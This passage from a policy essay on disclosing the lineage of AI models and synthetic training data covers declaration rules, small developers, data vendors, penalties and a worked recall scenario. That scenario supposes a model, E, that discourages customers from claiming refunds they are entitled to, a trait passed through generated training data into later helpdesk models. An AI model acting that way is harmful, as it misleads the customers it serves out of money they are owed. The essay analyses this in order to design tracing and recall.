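It is better for each developer to declare its base model and direct sources, and link to the declarations for each. Software can then assemble the chain of provenance. When a supplier refuses to provide information or has gone out of business, the developer should record the refusal or the gap, and shouldn't have to guess what is missing.

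### Unreleased models and scraped text

Linking fails for a developer's own unreleased models, since nobody else will file a declaration for them. Developers can argue that disclosing these models would reveal their research plans and that an internal code name means nothing to outsiders. But these models are also the most likely to be closely related to the new model. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish a stable identifier for each one, name its base model and state whether the new model shares that base. The developer would keep the fine-tuning data and prompts in a full record for the regulator. Helpdesk 1 would therefore appear on Helpdesk 2's public list, and Helpdesk 1's own sources, including E, would appear below it under the same naming rules as any other source.

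When a developer scrapes AI-written text and can't name the models that generated it, disclosing the crawl dates and a rough estimate of the AI-written share should be enough. The developer should also keep any AI label on a scraped page. The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* proposes a way to label a whole page or part of it, with optional fields for the model, its provider and a link to the prompt. A scraper could copy those fields into the dataset before discarding the page's HTML.

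The proposal is still a draft, the labels would be voluntary, and an author could fill them in incorrectly. A missing label shouldn't count as evidence that a human wrote the text. Model-written text that the developer itself posted online should count as deliberately generated data.

### Small developers and data vendors

Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Even if B had 100 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about

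6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is more than 500,000 times too small.

Those thresholds suit a proposal about frontier research, but they would leave large gaps in a lineage. SmolLM2, for example, has only 1.7 billion parameters but generated the 486 billion tokens in FinePhrase. A model's importance as a source depends on how many people train on its output, and many people can train on the output of a small open-weight model.

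The case for exempting small and open-source developers is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on them and that some would stop sharing their work. Requirements should therefore scale with reach. Anyone who releases a model or dataset for others to build on would keep a record, and an entry in the model card would satisfy the supply-chain duty. Only developers whose model or dataset had many users or downloads would have to file regularly. Hobbyists who share nothing would have no duty. The invented firm would have to give the travel agency a list but probably wouldn't have to file every quarter.

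Data vendors should have the same duty as developers, because the vendor knows which model it ran and the buyer doesn't. Buyers could easily avoid a rule for vendors alone by buying from abroad, so they should also have to ask which model was used and keep the reply. For data generated after the duty begins, a buyer who accepts "unknown" should have to explain why. This would remove the advantage that the EU form now gives to buying existing data over commissioning it. Vendors could object that the list exposes their methods, but the supply-chain design at least lets them limit who sees it.

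### Updates and penalties

The developer should publish a declaration with each release and correct it promptly on learning that an entry is wrong. A one-time declaration would soon be out of date, and frequent updates would create too much paperwork for regulators. A company would need to make a correction if, for example, it thought it was using Kimi and then learned that Moonshot had relayed its requests to Claude. The four-business-day limit in the American proposal would be reasonable for serious flaws but rather strict for a wrong version number. A regulator that receives filings could accept minor corrections every quarter.

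Penalties have to reflect the poor odds of detection. Suppose a developer expects to save $1 million by hiding a source, and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. A fine deters it only if

0.10 × fine > $1 million,

so the fine must be above $10 million. For a small firm with little to gain, a much lower fine would do. Better inspection also reduces the fine that a regulator needs, since doubling the chance of detection halves it.

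The American proposal would punish knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records. Both penalties are necessary, because a dishonest developer would delete its logs if only lies were punished. The proposal would also protect developers who correct their own mistakes in good faith, and it would not penalize anyone for a truthful disclosure alone. However, it would not give developers immunity under other state laws. For generating models, a separate safe harbour would have to cover contract claims by a provider such as P's.

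### Recalling a flaw in E

Suppose researchers publish evidence that E, release 1.0, tends to discourage customers from claiming refunds they are entitled to. E generated 8,000 training answers for Helpdesk 1, which generated half the training examples for Helpdesk 2, the model the travel agency now uses. Anyone can read the researchers' report, but it is hard to connect E with Helpdesk 2.

The table assumes that the firm has complied fully, that declarations are searchable, and that the scope rules above apply. The confidential-filing row also assumes that the firm has enough users to file. The times are illustrative.

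| Design | Who can make the connection | When the firm hears | When the travel agency hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Anyone who searches for E | Monday or Tuesday, perhaps from a researcher | Monday or Tuesday, if it uses a monitoring service |
| Confidential filing | The regulator and the firm | By Friday, in a letter from the regulator | The following week, from the firm or the regulator |
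| Supply-chain disclosure | The firm and the travel agency | Monday, if either checks its records; otherwise perhaps never | Monday, if it checks; otherwise when the firm tells it |
| Records on request | The firm, until the regulator asks | In the second week, when the regulator writes to every developer | After about six weeks, once the regulator has read the replies |
| No duty | The firm, if it kept a record | Whenever somebody remembers E | Only if the firm chooses to tell it |

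The firm could act on Monday under any of the four designs, because it has E in its own files. But it stopped using E more than a year ago, and its staff may have no reason to follow news about it. Under supply-chain disclosure, E's developer can't warn everyone, because people can download an open-weight model without leaving an address. If the flaw were in P, the provider could email its account holders the same day.

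Even the fastest design can fail if the scope rules change. If Helpdesk 2's public list covered only direct sources and Helpdesk 1 had no declaration, a search for E would find nothing. If the regulator received filings only from developers above the 10²⁶ threshold, it wouldn't know the firm existed.

Once it knows, the firm should ask Helpdesk 2 a few hundred refund questions under its customers' system prompts and compare the answers with B's. It should also ask about cancellations and compensation, in case a related habit was passed on more strongly. The 8,000 old answers are worth reading too, because this trait may be visible in ordinary customer-service text.

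If Helpdesk 2 has the habit, a correction to the system prompt might help for a few days. A proper repair would take longer, because the firm would have to remove E's answers, retrain Helpdesk 1, generate the 50,000 examples again and retrain Helpdesk 2.

A six-week delay could matter because, by the time a regulator's letter reached the invented firm, Helpdesk 2 might already be generating the training data for Helpdesk 3. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports a similar problem at OpenAI, which had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin habit, so the new model acquired the habit too.
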